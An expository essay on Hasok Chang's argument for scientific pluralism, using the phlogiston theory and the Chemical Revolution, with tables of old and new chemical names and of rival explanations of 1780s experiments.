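# Hasok Chang's case for keeping rival scientific systems alive, and whether phlogiston chemistry was abandoned too early

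## What was phlogiston, and what replaced it?

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, argues that chemists in the late eighteenth century should not have given up phlogiston, a substance they had believed was present in everything that burns. He uses the case to argue that every science should deliberately keep several systems of practice (roughly, ways of doing the science, each with its own aims) alive in each field instead of letting one replace the others.

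For much of the eighteenth century, phlogiston was the usual explanation of fire. Its supporters held that wood gives off phlogiston when it burns and that iron gives it off when it rusts. The French chemist Antoine-Laurent Lavoisier argued instead that the wood and the iron take in something from the air, which he named oxygen. European chemists gradually adopted his theory, and no chemist today believes in phlogiston. Historians call the change the Chemical Revolution. Philosophers have long used it as a model case of a better theory replacing a worse one, so it matters whether it was one. Chang (2016), in *History and Philosophy of Science in the Service of Scientific Pluralism*, reports that he became a pluralist because he could not honestly convince himself that the phlogiston theory was wrong, or even inferior to Lavoisier's.

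### Stahl's fire material

A burning log gives out light and heat, and it seemed natural to suppose that the fire had been hidden in the log all along. Georg Ernst Stahl (1659–1734) was a German professor of medicine who, according to *Georg Ernst Stahl* (Hahn, 2026), had been interested in metallurgy, fermentation and dyeing since his youth. He called this hidden fire phlogiston and related it to work at the furnace.

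In *Zymotechnia fundamentalis* (1697), Stahl described fusing sulphur with an alkali salt to make liver of sulphur, a red, foul-tasting substance. A quarter of an hour in the fire turned it into a white, bitter salt. Heating this salt with charcoal brought back the liver of sulphur, again within a quarter of an hour, and he claimed that one could repeat the change a hundred times. He concluded that the fire drove phlogiston out and the charcoal put it back. He added that charcoal and fat also restore phlogiston to metals that have lost it. When a metal is heated or rusts, it becomes a calx, an earthy, crumbly substance that chemists now call a metal oxide. This process is called calcination. In the reverse process, reduction, Stahl held that the calx takes up phlogiston and becomes a metal again, able to melt and to bend under the hammer.

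Stahl wrote in 1718 that nobody could find phlogiston outside its compounds, and that he had therefore named it after what it does, from the Greek for "inflammable". He thought that fats, coal, bitumen and sulphur were full of it, and that water, common salt and sand held little or none.

Kim (2008), in *The ‘Instrumental’ Reality of Phlogiston*, traces the classic demonstration with metals to the Paris chemist Étienne-François Geoffroy. By 1709 Geoffroy had used a large burning glass to turn iron, copper, tin and lead into glassy masses, and had then restored each metal by melting these masses on charcoal. He spoke of a "sulphur principle", but later chemists absorbed the result into the phlogiston theory and credited it to Stahl.

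### Why burning, rusting and breathing went together

Phlogistonists saw calcination, including the rusting of iron, as a kind of slow burning, though rusting and burning look nothing alike. They reasoned that if a calx needs something from a highly combustible body to become metal, then the metal must have lost that same thing in becoming a calx. Both processes also stop early in closed vessels. A candle goes out before the wax is gone, and a metal in a small vessel stops calcining before all of it has turned to calx. Phlogistonists explained both facts by saying that air can take up only so much phlogiston, after which no more can leave the burning body. This spent air does not support life either, so they took breathing to be a third case, in which an animal sheds phlogiston into the air through its lungs.

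Chang counts this grouping among the theory's real achievements, and Lavoisier largely kept it while changing the explanation. Lavoisier's memoir on combustion, reprinted in English in *Elements and Atoms*, offered a single hypothesis for combustion and calcination and, in part, for respiration.

Phlogiston theory also offered an explanation for the properties that metals share. Chang (2012) points out in *Water*, a lecture given in São Paulo, that if all metals are rich in phlogiston, this common ingredient explains why they are shiny, malleable and good conductors of electricity.

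### Smelting an ore, told twice

Smelters extracted metal from ore with charcoal for centuries before anyone had a theory of how this worked. Tin is a convenient example because its main ore is already an oxide, or in the older language a natural calx. The smelter mixes crushed ore with charcoal, heats the mixture, and drains off the liquid tin.

A phlogistonist would have said that charcoal must be rich in phlogiston, because it burns readily and leaves little behind. On this view, when charcoal is heated with tin calx in a furnace, its phlogiston passes into the calx, turning the calx into tin and leaving the charcoal as ash.

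In the oxygen theory, the transfer goes the other way, from the ore to the charcoal. The ore is tin combined with oxygen. When the two are heated together, carbon in the charcoal takes the oxygen from the ore, leaving tin and forming a gas that Lavoisier called carbonic acid and that is now called carbon dioxide. The ash is only the mineral matter that was already in the charcoal.

In *Philip Ball argues that phlogiston was actually a pretty good idea*, the science writer calls phlogiston "the mirror image of the oxygen theory", and the description fits smelting well. Where phlogistonists saw a calx gain phlogiston, Lavoisier's followers saw it lose oxygen. But the symmetry breaks down when the materials are weighed. By modern atomic weights, if all the carbon becomes carbon dioxide, 151 grams of tin oxide (the calx) and 12 grams of carbon yield 119 grams of tin and 44 grams of gas. The tin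 weighs less than the calx it came from. Lavoisier's followers expected this because the calx had lost oxygen, but phlogistonists had to explain how it could gain an ingredient and become lighter.

Heat was a problem for Lavoisier's theory, which attributed the heat of a fire to a weightless fluid called caloric. As Chang (2010) describes the theory in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, oxygen gas consists of an "oxygen base" combined with caloric. In burning, the base joins the fuel and the caloric escapes as heat. Lavoisier therefore placed the source of fire in the air, whereas Stahl had placed it in the fuel, but both men relied on a fire substance that nobody could isolate, and physicists later dropped caloric too. Lavoisier also coined the word "oxygen" from Greek roots meaning "acid-former" because he mistakenly believed that every acid contains it. Hydrochloric acid contains none.

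### Old names and new

Most of the relevant entries below come from the table of simple substances in Lavoisier's *Elements of Chemistry*, which lists his new names beside the old ones.

| Name in phlogiston chemistry | Lavoisier's name | Modern name |
|---|---|---|
| Dephlogisticated air | Oxygen | Oxygen |
| Inflammable air | Hydrogen | Hydrogen |
| Phlogisticated air | Azote | Nitrogen |
| Fixed air | Carbonic acid | Carbon dioxide |
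| Calx | Oxide | Metal oxide |
| Matter of fire or heat | Caloric | No counterpart |
| Phlogiston | No counterpart | No counterpart |

The rows match substances, and the older names were based on a theory. "Dephlogisticated air" meant air with its phlogiston removed. According to the theory, things burn fiercely in such air because it can absorb a great deal more phlogiston.

### Four chemists and their dates

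Henry Cavendish (1731–1810), an Englishman, collected inflammable air by dissolving metals in acids and for a time believed that this gas was phlogiston itself. Joseph Priestley (1733–1804), also English, was the first to publish the discovery of dephlogisticated air and never gave up phlogiston. He went into exile in Pennsylvania because of his support for the French Revolution. Richard Kirwan (1733–1812), an Irishman, developed perhaps the best worked-out phlogiston theory of the late 1780s, according to Kusch's long criticism of Chang, *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (2015). Lavoisier (1743–1794) had a laboratory at the Paris Arsenal and learned much of his chemistry of gases by repeating Cavendish's and Priestley's experiments.

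- **1766.** Cavendish reports that metals dissolving in acids give off inflammable air.
- **1772.** Lavoisier learns from his colleague Guyton de Morveau that metals gain weight on calcination, and starts burning phosphorus and sulphur in enclosed air.
- **1774.** In August Priestley heats the red calx of mercury and collects dephlogisticated air. The Swedish pharmacist Carl Wilhelm Scheele had made the gas by 1772 but did not publish until 1777.
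- **1781–1783.** Cavendish obtains water by exploding inflammable air with dephlogisticated air, and Priestley turns lead calx into lead by heating it in inflammable air. Each side claims both results.
- **1787.** Kirwan publishes his *Essay on Phlogiston*. Lavoisier and three allies publish a new system of chemical names.
- **1789.** Lavoisier publishes his textbook, the *Traité élémentaire de chimie*. According to Lavoisier, in *Preface to Elements of Chemistry*, it grew out of a paper on chemical names that he had read to the Academy of Sciences in April 1787.
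- **1791.** Kirwan concedes defeat.
- **1794.** Lavoisier dies at the guillotine.

### The story of the balance

In the popular version of these events, phlogistonists said that metals lose phlogiston when they turn to calx, but Lavoisier weighed the metals and showed that they gain weight. In this version, the theory fell because phlogiston would have to have negative weight, which is absurd. Kim describes a similar classic scholarly account, in which phlogiston was an imaginary substance and the weight anomaly brought on the revolution.

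Historians and philosophers had abandoned the simple form of this story well before Chang's book *Is Water H2O?* appeared in 2012, as Chang himself says. One problem is that Lavoisier knew about the weight gain in 1772 but did not immediately drop phlogiston. Kusch summarises three sealed notes that Lavoisier left with the Academy. In the first he proposed that burning phosphorus absorbs air, in the second that it also releases phlogiston, and only in the third that the whole process could be described without phlogiston. His public argument was also more careful than the simple story suggests. He wrote that if he could explain combustion "in just as natural a manner" without phlogiston, Stahl's system would be "shaken to its foundations". He was claiming to have made phlogiston unnecessary, which is weaker than claiming to have disproved it. When he did attack the theory, in the essay translated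 in *Lavoisier's "Reflections on phlogiston" I* (2015), weight was one of several objections. He also complained that his French contemporaries had replaced Stahl's theory with systems that contradicted one another, and that they could not agree on whether phlogiston passes through glass or how it gives bodies colour and smell.

The phlogistonists could also explain the weight gain by saying that a metal takes up something heavy, such as water or fixed air, while its phlogiston leaves. Few of them resorted to giving phlogiston negative weight. The philosopher Andrew Pyle, whom Chang quotes, wrote in 2000 that the weight gain was a genuine difficulty but not a "knock-down refutation". Historians of chemistry had meanwhile begun to doubt that there was a single grand phlogiston theory to refute. Kim, building on work that Frederic Holmes published in 1989, argues that French chemists before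 Lavoisier had a well-ordered research programme on salts, in which phlogiston was one fairly ordinary substance among many.

Pyle and the philosophers Alan Musgrave and Philip Kitcher accept that Lavoisier had little overall advantage until about 1783, but they maintain that chemists were right to side with him afterwards. Chang goes further and denies that the later evidence settled the matter.

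### What Kuhn added

Much of the vocabulary of the dispute comes from the American historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), his best-known book, made it easier to see the phlogistonists as rational. Kuhn held that scientists in a settled field work within one paradigm, a shared stock of theory, methods and model solutions, and that in a revolution they replace it with another.

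Kuhn held that rival paradigms are incommensurable, meaning that they share no standard of meaning, method or value by which anyone could fully compare them. Chang thinks this was clearly true of the methods and standards in the Chemical Revolution, but finds a difference in meaning more debatable. The two sides did well on different problems and judged success differently. A chemist who cares most about making the weights add up has good reason to choose oxygen, while one who cares most about why metals resemble each other has good reason to choose phlogiston, and more measurements would not settle which question matters more. Kuhn thought Priestley was unreasonable to hold out for so long, but he also wrote that the historian will find no "point at which resistance becomes illogical or unscientific".

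The resemblance of metals also illustrates what later writers call Kuhn loss, in which a new theory fails to solve a problem that the old one solved. Lavoisier's table lists seventeen metals, all as simple substances, so chemists who adopted his system could no longer use a common ingredient to explain why metals are shiny.

Kuhn regarded such losses as an expected by-product of progress because he was a monist, as Chang believes many working scientists are. Monists hold that each field should have only one accepted theory or system at a time, so a new one must replace all of the old one, including the parts that worked well. Chang agrees that revolutions bring such losses but asks why chemists had to accept them, when some could have kept using phlogiston for the problems it handled well while others worked with oxygen.

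## What does Chang's pluralism ask scientists to do?

Chang calls his alternative to monism "active normative epistemic pluralism". In a passage Kusch quotes from *Is Water H2O?*, Chang defines it as advocating "the cultivation of multiple systems of practice in any given field of science".

Philosophers use "pluralism" for many positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) surveys them and remarks that a general commitment to plurality is hardly more informative than a science administrator's commitment to diversity. Most of what distinguishes Chang's version is therefore in the three adjectives.

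### Active, normative, epistemic

Chang calls his pluralism "active" because he wants scientists to do more than tolerate rival systems. A tolerant chemist in 1795 might have left Priestley alone in Pennsylvania, but Priestley's chemistry would then have died with him unless somebody trained students in it. In a review of *Is Water H2O?*, Schummer (2013) interprets Chang's commitment as including support from society for the alternatives.

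Chang calls his pluralism "unapologetically normative", meaning that he is saying how science ought to be (quoted in Gordin 2014, *The Tory Interpretation of History*). He adds that a field with only one system is probably unhealthy and may need reform. A historian could show that most sciences have contained several schools without recommending this, since a field may have many schools simply because its members cannot settle anything. Schummer therefore separates two historical claims in Chang's book. The first is that several consistent approaches have always competed, with none clearly superior. The second, on which Chang's advice depends, is that sciences did best by their own aims when this was so.

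Chang's pluralism is epistemic, meaning that it concerns how people should seek knowledge. One can accept it without believing that the world itself is disorderly, though some pluralists do believe that. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites John Dupré, who wrote of a "disorder of things", and Nancy Cartwright, who regards the belief that Newton's laws apply outside well-controlled set-ups as an article of faith. Chang makes his point with a joke about a schoolboy whose essay on "My Dog" is identical to his brother's. When the teacher asks whether he copied it, he says no, it's the same dog. Chang hopes that people will one day laugh in the same way at the idea that one reality allows only one right theory.

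### Systems of practice

Chang defines a system of practice as a "coherent set of epistemic activities performed with a view to achieve certain aims". An epistemic activity is something people do to acquire, assess or use knowledge. In *Active Knowledge*, the first chapter of *Realism for Realistic People* (2022), he uses Lavoisier's chemistry as an example. Its activities included producing reactions, collecting the gases, identifying substances by standard tests, burning organic substances to analyse them, and weighing what went in and came out. Its aims included finding out what substances are made of, classifying them and explaining their reactions. The activities belong together because they serve these aims. For instance, weighing let a chemist track a substance from one compound into another.

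Kusch at one point misquotes Chang's definition of a system as a coherent set of epistemic "principles". Principles are statements, and an organised set of statements is a theory, but Chang wants to get away from theories as the unit of analysis. He thinks much scientific knowledge is the ability to do something, such as sequence DNA or measure humidity. Even defining a unit of measurement depends on such abilities. "One kilogram" has a fixed meaning only because people build instruments, agree on procedures and sit on committees to monitor how others use the term. So two groups could accept the same theory and still belong to different systems if they did different things with it for different ends.

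Kuhn's paradigms are closer to Chang's systems, since they too include more than theory. Chang describes his notion as more precise and more flexible. It specifies the components of a system and what holds them together, and it doesn't imply that a field normally has only one system. A reviewer of *Science after the Practice Turn in the Philosophy, History, and Social Studies*, a volume in which Chang developed his notion, thought the idea added nothing to older accounts of purposeful action, such as John Dewey's theory of inquiry.

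A system is held together by "operational coherence", which Chang, in *Pragmatism, Perspectivism, and the Historicity of Science*, explains as actions fitting together in a way that helps people achieve their aims. Lighting a match takes a little of it, and running a satellite navigation network takes a great deal. It differs from logical consistency, because beliefs can be free of contradiction and still not help anyone do anything.

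It is harder to say where one system stops and the next begins. According to Jacoby's *Partitioning Scientific Practice* (2018), Chang would group scientists by their aims and by what they do to achieve them. But aims can be broad or narrow, so the same laboratories might count as one system or as four. Schummer thinks Chang exaggerated the separation between the five systems he found in nineteenth-century atomic chemistry, and notes that Chang calls them "contemporary fictions". Unclear boundaries may not matter much to a historian, but they matter more to someone who has to decide whether a field has too few systems.

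### Why want several?

Kusch finds three general motives for pluralism in the 2012 book. The first is humility: the world is inexhaustibly complex, so people will do better with several approaches to it. In his lecture, Chang borrows Priestley's image of knowledge as a circle of light, whose boundary with the surrounding dark grows as the circle does. Chang doesn't need the world to be inexhaustibly complex, though. People of limited ability have a reason to spread their efforts even if the final truth turns out to be simple, because they do not yet know what it is. This motive therefore doesn't have to rest on a claim about the world, the kind of claim that "epistemic" was meant to avoid.

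Chang's second motive is political. He holds that liberal democracy is the best way to organise a society and that pluralism is central to it, so pluralism should also be central to science, which is a kind of society. This is the weakest of the three motives. One common reason for protecting dissenters is that they have rights as citizens, which doesn't apply to theories. Even if the analogy holds, it mostly supports tolerating rival systems rather than keeping them alive, just as a liberal state must let a small party campaign but need not keep it going after its voters have left.

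The third motive is the failure of reductionism, the hope that scientists could in principle derive economics from psychology, psychology from biology, and so on down to physics. According to Kusch, Chang doubts reductionism because the series of ever more basic units has no end and wholes are sometimes simpler than their parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds the philosopher Jerry Fodor's well-known argument that economists need concepts of their own, because events they rightly treat as alike, such as a payment in coins and a payment by bank transfer, may have nothing in common physically. This is a good reason to have economics as well as physics, but it gives no reason to have two rival systems within economics or within chemistry, which is what Chang recommends.

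The encyclopedia also reports that some pluralists, among them Stéphanie Ruphy, prefer to argue from particular cases at particular times rather than from a general picture of science. Chang's advice covers every field, so he needs benefits that scientists could expect in any of them. He lists seven. Four are benefits of toleration, which come from letting systems develop side by side, and three are benefits of interaction, which come when people working in different systems deal with one another.

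### The benefits of toleration

Chang calls the first benefit hedging. Nobody can predict how a science will develop, so it is prudent to keep several lines of inquiry open. He cites the philosopher Larry Laudan, who used the history of science to argue that today's theories are insecure too. He also cites Kyle Stanford, who worries about alternatives that scientists have not yet thought of. Stanford's argument supports Chang's case less, because keeping known rivals alive does not protect against unknown ones.

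Chang also puts the point in terms of probability. Suppose chemists give theory A a 90 per cent chance of being true and theory B a 10 per cent chance. An experiment then produces a result that is ten times as likely if B is true as if A is true. By Bayes's rule, the odds change from 9 to 1 in favour of A to 10 to 9 in favour of B, and B's probability rises to about 53 per cent. Chemists who had already stopped considering B would not notice this change. Chang concludes that scientists should watch every theory with a non-negligible probability for "signs of life".

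As Chang points out, someone who believes in one final truth can accept all of this. But the calculation by itself only justifies watching a theory, which takes much less work than cultivating it. To justify cultivating B, Chang needs a further premise, such as the plausible one that chemists who believe in B are the most likely to think of the experiment that would favour it. Even then, the case for hedging weakens as the evidence comes in, and it disappears if B's probability falls close to zero.

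The second benefit is that different systems can cover different domains. Physicists use classical mechanics for bridges and quantum mechanics for atoms, although the two theories contradict each other about what matter is like. Chang thinks they should feel free to keep both, since each works well in its own domain.

The third benefit, the satisfaction of different aims, arises when people study the same things but want to know different things about them. Some nineteenth-century chemists wanted to know only the proportions by weight in which elements combine, while others wanted to know what held the atoms together. Chang argues that since people want many things from science, no single system is likely to provide them all. This benefit is the one most closely tied to phlogiston, because the theory offered an explanation of why metals are alike. Unlike hedging, it also gives a reason to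 keep rival systems permanently, because new evidence need not change what people want to know.

The fourth is multiple satisfaction, in which several systems achieve the same aim in different ways. Chang wants to keep the versions of quantum mechanics developed by Heisenberg, Schrödinger, Dirac, Feynman and Bohm, because each gives its own kind of insight even where the predictions are the same. He recalls the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who complained that English physicists could understand nothing without a mechanical model. Chang replies that if the English are like that, they are entitled to their models. Few physicists would object to having several formulations, but a physicist can learn three of them without joining a rival school. Bohm's version comes closest to a real rival, because it gives particles definite positions at all times. The example shows the value of having several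 accounts, but not whether a field also needs several communities.

### The benefits of interaction

Chang's favourite example of integration, the first benefit of interaction, is the global positioning system. As he describes it, engineers use Newtonian physics to keep the satellites in place, and special and general relativity to correct their atomic clocks, which obey quantum mechanics. The system maps a round earth on a grid that treats the earth as stationary, then gives people on the ground directions as though the earth were flat. A monist can easily answer this example, because Newtonian physics is a very good approximation to relativity at the speeds of satellites, and a flat map is a good approximation to a small piece of a globe. An engineer who believed only in the most accurate theories could use all these shortcuts and know why they work. Building the system did not require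 anyone to keep flat-earth geography alive as a rival school. Chang also cites Sandra Mitchell, a philosopher of biology, who argues that biologists can understand something as complex as an insect colony only by combining different models.

Co-optation, or borrowing from a rival, gives Chang a much better example. Lavoisier built his chemistry partly on phlogistonists' results, namely Priestley's production of oxygen and Cavendish's work on water. Chang argues that Lavoisier might not have found these things himself, because the constraints of working in any one system may keep people from producing the very results they need. By Chang's account, Priestley was trying to make air with the phlogiston taken out of it, an aim that made sense only to a phlogistonist, and he produced the gas that became central to Lavoisier's theory. The example is better because the two systems were rivals, their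 chemists worked on the same problems in the same years, and Lavoisier gained a great deal by borrowing.

The last benefit is competition. Chang thinks it makes scientists notice their own assumptions and stops them getting away with weak arguments, and he complains that philosophers treat it only as a way of keeping score. A rival group's success may also draw scientists' attention to an aim they have neglected. He would even keep failing systems, as reminders of worthwhile aims that nobody has achieved.

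Jacoby reads Chang as one of several pluralists who give each unit of practice a kind of autonomy, so that people in one unit cannot criticise or reject another. If that is right, it is hard to see how competition could expose anyone's weak arguments. Chang might answer that outsiders can still point out where a system fails by its own aims. Lavoisier did something like this when he complained that phlogistonists contradicted one another. But outsiders would still have little basis for criticising the aims themselves.

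### Reviving what scientists threw away

Chang asks the scientific community as a whole to maintain "as many of the best systems as we can afford". He does not ask every chemist to practise more than one, but he asks specialists not to use the success of their own system to suppress other systems or to declare those systems' questions illegitimate. The systems to be maintained will include new ones and old ones that scientists gave up, and Chang turns to historians and philosophers for the old ones.

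He calls this work "complementary science". As Gordin describes it, its practitioners look for forgotten theories and phenomena, try to reproduce the phenomena with modern equipment, and if possible add to what scientists know. Chang found one such phenomenon in an 1806 paper by Charles Sylvester. Sylvester spread a thin coat of silver nitrate solution on glass, laid a bit of zinc wire in the middle, and watched a tree of silver grow out from the wire. Chang repeated this with copper wire and a clear plastic envelope. Chemists have long known that copper in such a solution gets coated with silver, but here the silver keeps growing on top of silver, in sharp branches. Chang reports that this surprises many professional chemists.

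The silver tree is a good advertisement for reading old journals. It is weaker evidence for reviving old systems, because a chemist can study the tree without giving up any part of modern chemistry. Gordin wrote in 2014 that Chang was, as far as he knew, still the only person practising complementary science under that name, although Chang had also involved his students. Each year's group inherited the notes of the one before, and some of the results appeared in a book on chlorine. The University of Cambridge's *Professor Hasok Chang*, his staff page, lists another book near completion, *How Does A Battery Work?*

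Philosophers' second job is to keep asking questions that specialists have put aside. A specialist may ignore a question because it is too general, because it threatens a basic belief, or because everyone in the field already agrees on the answer. Chang thinks that such questions may matter later and that somebody should preserve them. He also wants this work to reach schools and the public.

It is unclear how much authority this gives philosophers. In a footnote to the lecture, Chang says that philosophers can be critical of specialist science without being prescriptive. But in the book he says that a field with a single system may need reform, which sounds like a prescription. The two remarks are consistent if philosophers only propose and scientists decide, but then a field whose members are content with one system can reject the proposal.

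### "Many things go"

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who called his view of science anarchistic, is famous for the slogan "anything goes". Gordin reports that Chang's version is "Many things go". Chang needs this distinction because critics suspect pluralists of relativism, the view that each system is right by its own standards and that there is no other way to be right.

Chang replies that nature limits what people can do. A group can choose its aims and concepts, but not whether its procedures work. Lead won't melt in warm water even if someone decides that it will. Chang holds that reality contributes to knowledge only through operational coherence, which constrains people because their activities can fail. He quotes Dewey's remark that people know some methods of inquiry are better than others in the same way they know this about surgery or farming. Farmers in different climates grow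 different crops by different methods, and in every climate some of them farm badly.

This answers the crude form of the charge of relativism. A more careful critic will say that success depends on aims, and that Chang lets each system set its own aims. Ross (2025), in a doctoral thesis at McMaster University, argues that neither Chang nor Helen Longino, another leading pluralist, has firmly separated pluralism from relativism.

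Astrology shows why it is hard for Chang to keep out fringe theories. Astrologers calculate the positions of planets, draw up charts and interpret them by shared rules, and these activities fit together well enough. If their aim is to predict what will happen to people, they fail, and Chang can reject astrology for that reason. But their aim might instead be to give clients a satisfying understanding of their lives, and many clients are satisfied. Chang could reply that this is not an epistemic aim, but he counts understanding and even the "joy of understanding" among the things scientists may seek. He would have to explain why a physicist's satisfaction with a mechanical model counts and a client's satisfaction with a horoscope doesn't. A good answer may be that the model also has to agree with measurements, but that standard applies to all systems alike and does not follow from the definition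 of a system of practice. Gordin observes that Chang treats the problem of keeping out fringe theories "surprisingly casually".

### Which systems deserve support?

Even if everyone agrees to exclude astrology, a funding body still has to choose among the remaining systems. Chang makes at least three suggestions. He says scientists should monitor any theory with a non-negligible probability, maintain as many of the best systems as resources allow, and keep some failing systems as reminders.

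These conflict with one another. A failing system is not one of the best, and its theory may have a negligible probability. If the experts who estimate the probabilities all belong to the dominant system, they will also tend to give its rivals low ones. Deciding which systems are best is even harder. Kusch quotes Chang as recommending that scientists cultivate *incommensurable* systems, so a funding body would have no common standard for ranking them. It could judge each system by its own aims, but this favours people with easy aims. A group that sets out only to record combining weights may succeed completely, while one that tries to explain why atoms combine may fail for fifty years and still be doing more valuable work.

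Chang requires, at minimum, that a system enable people to achieve some aim connected with knowledge. He does not provide a way to rank the systems that meet this condition, and perhaps no one could. Committees already use judgement to divide money between projects with different aims. Chang's work would mainly tell them to support more than one system, and would give them very little help in choosing which ones.

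### What changed after 2012

Chang's later work makes pluralism part of a larger philosophy of knowledge. In *Realism*, the fifth chapter of *Realism for Realistic People*, Chang (2022) defines scientific realism as a commitment to learn as much as possible about realities, and rejects the usual definition of it as the thesis that science tells the truth about the world. He uses the plural "realities" because he thinks people's concepts help determine what counts as a thing. This commitment is a reason to be a pluralist, because people who use several systems may learn things that people using one would miss. Schummer's review shows that the 2012 book already contained an "active realism" of this kind, which Chang now calls "activist realism".

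The new version is no stricter about which systems qualify. Chang writes in *Realism* that inquiry should explore many directions "with no in-principle restrictions". All the sorting then happens later, when people find out by trying which activities are coherent. This is an attractive principle of free inquiry, but it is less helpful to anyone with a limited budget, who has to decide what to try first.

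Chang has also become more specific about what historians should do. In *Presentist History for Pluralist Science*, Chang (2021) recommends writing the history of the losers, to find something good that scientists have neglected and bring it into the present. He admits that such history presumes that the dominant system in a field is not the only good one. This presumption will incline a historian to see merit in the losers, much as admiration for Lavoisier will incline one to see their faults.

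The largest change concerns truth. In his chapter on pragmatism, Chang proposes that a statement is true in a given situation if people need to believe it to carry out a coherent activity. Truth then comes in degrees and has a limited domain, so Newton's mechanics remains true of large, slow objects. By this standard, some statements about phlogiston could also be true. When Priestley heated lead calx in inflammable air and got lead, he relied on the belief that the gas would supply the phlogiston the calx lacked.

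Whether he *needed* the belief depends on how one describes what he was doing. If he was putting phlogiston back into a calx, he could hardly have done it without believing in phlogiston. But Lavoisier could also heat a powder in a gas to get a metal, while believing something else.

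## Did the experiments of the 1780s show that phlogiston was wrong?

In a 1783 experiment with lead calx and inflammable air, Priestley thought he had observed phlogiston entering a metal. Lavoisier and Cavendish soon offered two other explanations of the result. Chemists went on to disagree similarly about two more experiments, one that produced water and one that decomposed it. Chang and his critics disagree about whether such results, taken together, had given chemists compelling reasons to abandon phlogiston by about 1790.

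### Lead calx in inflammable air

At the time, Priestley believed that inflammable air was phlogiston. If he was right, a calx heated in the gas should absorb it and turn into metal. He filled a glass jar with inflammable air, stood it upside down in a trough of water, and put minium, a red calx of lead, inside. When he heated the minium with sunlight through a large lens, it turned into lead, the gas almost completely disappeared, and water rose in its place. Priestley concluded that the calx "was actually imbibing something from the air", and that this could only be phlogiston. He also tried other gases, according to *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791* (Blumenthal and Ladyman, 2017). Less of the alkaline air (ammonia) disappeared, and the remaining gases did not disappear at all.

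The result troubled Lavoisier until he heard that Cavendish had made water from inflammable air and dephlogisticated air. He then reasoned that something must leave lead calx when it turns into lead, because it becomes lighter. He said this was oxygen, which combined with the inflammable air to form water that dropped unseen into the trough. When Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury, he found the water. Blumenthal and Ladyman point out that Priestley had overlooked evidence of his own. He had once written that he always used mercury where water might affect the result. He had also driven gas out of red lead by heating it, but he did not ask where that gas had gone in this experiment.

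Priestley first thought that minium, a calx of lead, became lead by absorbing inflammable air (hydrogen), which he identified with phlogiston. Weighing the solid before and after the reaction shows that this is wrong. By modern atomic weights, 686 grams of minium react with 8 grams of hydrogen to give 622 grams of lead and 72 grams of water. If the minium had simply absorbed the gas, the solid would have gained 8 grams, but it loses 64. Priestley stopped identifying inflammable air with phlogiston in 1784.

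He kept phlogiston, however, because Cavendish had a new version of the theory. Cavendish now preferred the view that inflammable air is water combined with phlogiston. On this view, the inflammable air in the jar gives its phlogiston to the calx and leaves ordinary water behind. Cavendish also held that a calx contains water, which it gives up when it turns back into metal. His theory could therefore explain both the water over the mercury and the lighter solid, as Lavoisier's could.

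### Making water

Cavendish began his experiments on water in 1781. He mixed inflammable air with dephlogisticated air, fired the mixture with an electric spark, and found drops of water and no loss of weight. He delayed publishing, partly because the water contained a little nitrous acid that he could not explain. He eventually traced the acid to small amounts of phlogisticated air (nitrogen) in his gases.

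Lavoisier could have been the first to find that burning inflammable air produces water. He thought that oxygen made acids, so he looked for an acid in 1777 and again in 1781–82, did not find one, and missed the water. In June 1783 Cavendish's assistant, Charles Blagden, told him about the water in Paris. Lavoisier concluded that water is a compound of oxygen and inflammable air, which he renamed hydrogen, or "water-maker". This also solved an older problem. Phlogistonists had always been able to explain the inflammable air given off when a metal dissolved in dilute acid by saying that it came from the metal. Lavoisier had had no explanation, but now he could say that it came from the water.

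Cavendish thought water was an element already present in both gases. He took inflammable air to be water with too much phlogiston, and dephlogisticated air to be water with too little. When the two exploded together, the excess made up the shortage and left plain water.

Scheele had a different phlogiston theory, which did fail. He had burned inflammable air over water, so he too missed the water that formed. He concluded that the two gases had combined to form heat, which escaped through the glass. On this theory, a closed vessel should become lighter when something burns inside it, but chemists found that it does not. Blumenthal and Ladyman quote the chemist Leonhardi, who wrote in 1790 that Scheele's idea had "lost all approbation".

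### The gun barrel

In 1785 Lavoisier decomposed water in front of an audience. He passed steam through a red-hot gun barrel packed with iron filings and collected inflammable air and some unchanged water at the other end. He said the iron had taken oxygen from the steam and released the hydrogen. As he expected, the weight the barrel gained plus the weight of the gas equalled the weight of the water that had disappeared.

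Cavendish's theory also explains this result. The hot iron gives its phlogiston to some of the steam, which becomes inflammable air. The iron also takes up some water and becomes a calx, which makes the barrel heavier.

Lavoisier announced that a pound of water requires 0.86866273 pounds of oxygen and 0.13133727 pounds of hydrogen. The modern proportions are about 0.888 and 0.112. His figure for oxygen was about 2 per cent too low and that for hydrogen about 17 per cent too high, so only the first decimal place of each was right. The eighth place would stand for about five millionths of a gram, and such digits can only have come from his arithmetic. The fact that the two figures add up to exactly one is not evidence of their accuracy, because the fractions of a whole always do.

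Kusch reports that the demonstration convinced many of the colleagues who saw it, but that many phlogistonists doubted both Lavoisier's interpretation and his precision. They were right to doubt his precision. They also had a theoretical reason for doubt. The reaction that makes water gives off a great deal of heat, which suggested to them that the gases need not weigh the same as the water. Lavoisier's supporters saw balanced weights as a sign of careful work, but someone who did not expect a balance had no reason to see them that way. Kusch calls this an experimenters' regress, because the two sides could not agree on the result without agreeing on who had experimented competently, and could not agree on that without agreeing on the result. He thinks that chemists got out of it by deciding whom to trust.

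However, false precision in the decimals does little to weaken Lavoisier's account of water, because the account requires only that the weights balance approximately. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2018) report in *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766–1791* that a very detailed experiment by Lavoisier's colleagues had confirmed this approximate balance by about 1790.

### Why weighing could not decide

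Writing the two theories in symbols shows how Cavendish could match Lavoisier each time. Let W be a portion of water, φ phlogiston and E the earthy part of a metal. In Cavendish's theory, a metal is E + φ, its calx is E + W, inflammable air is W + φ, and dephlogisticated air is W − φ. For Lavoisier, let M be a metal, O oxygen and H hydrogen. The symbols show what is in each substance but not the amounts, which are given in the modern equations.

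| Experiment | Lavoisier | Cavendish | Modern equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead calx heated in inflammable air | (M + O) + H → M + (H + O) | (E + W) + (W + φ) → (E + φ) + 2W | Pb₃O₄ + 4H₂ → 3Pb + 4H₂O |
| The two gases exploded together | H + O → (H + O) | (W + φ) + (W − φ) → 2W | 2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O |
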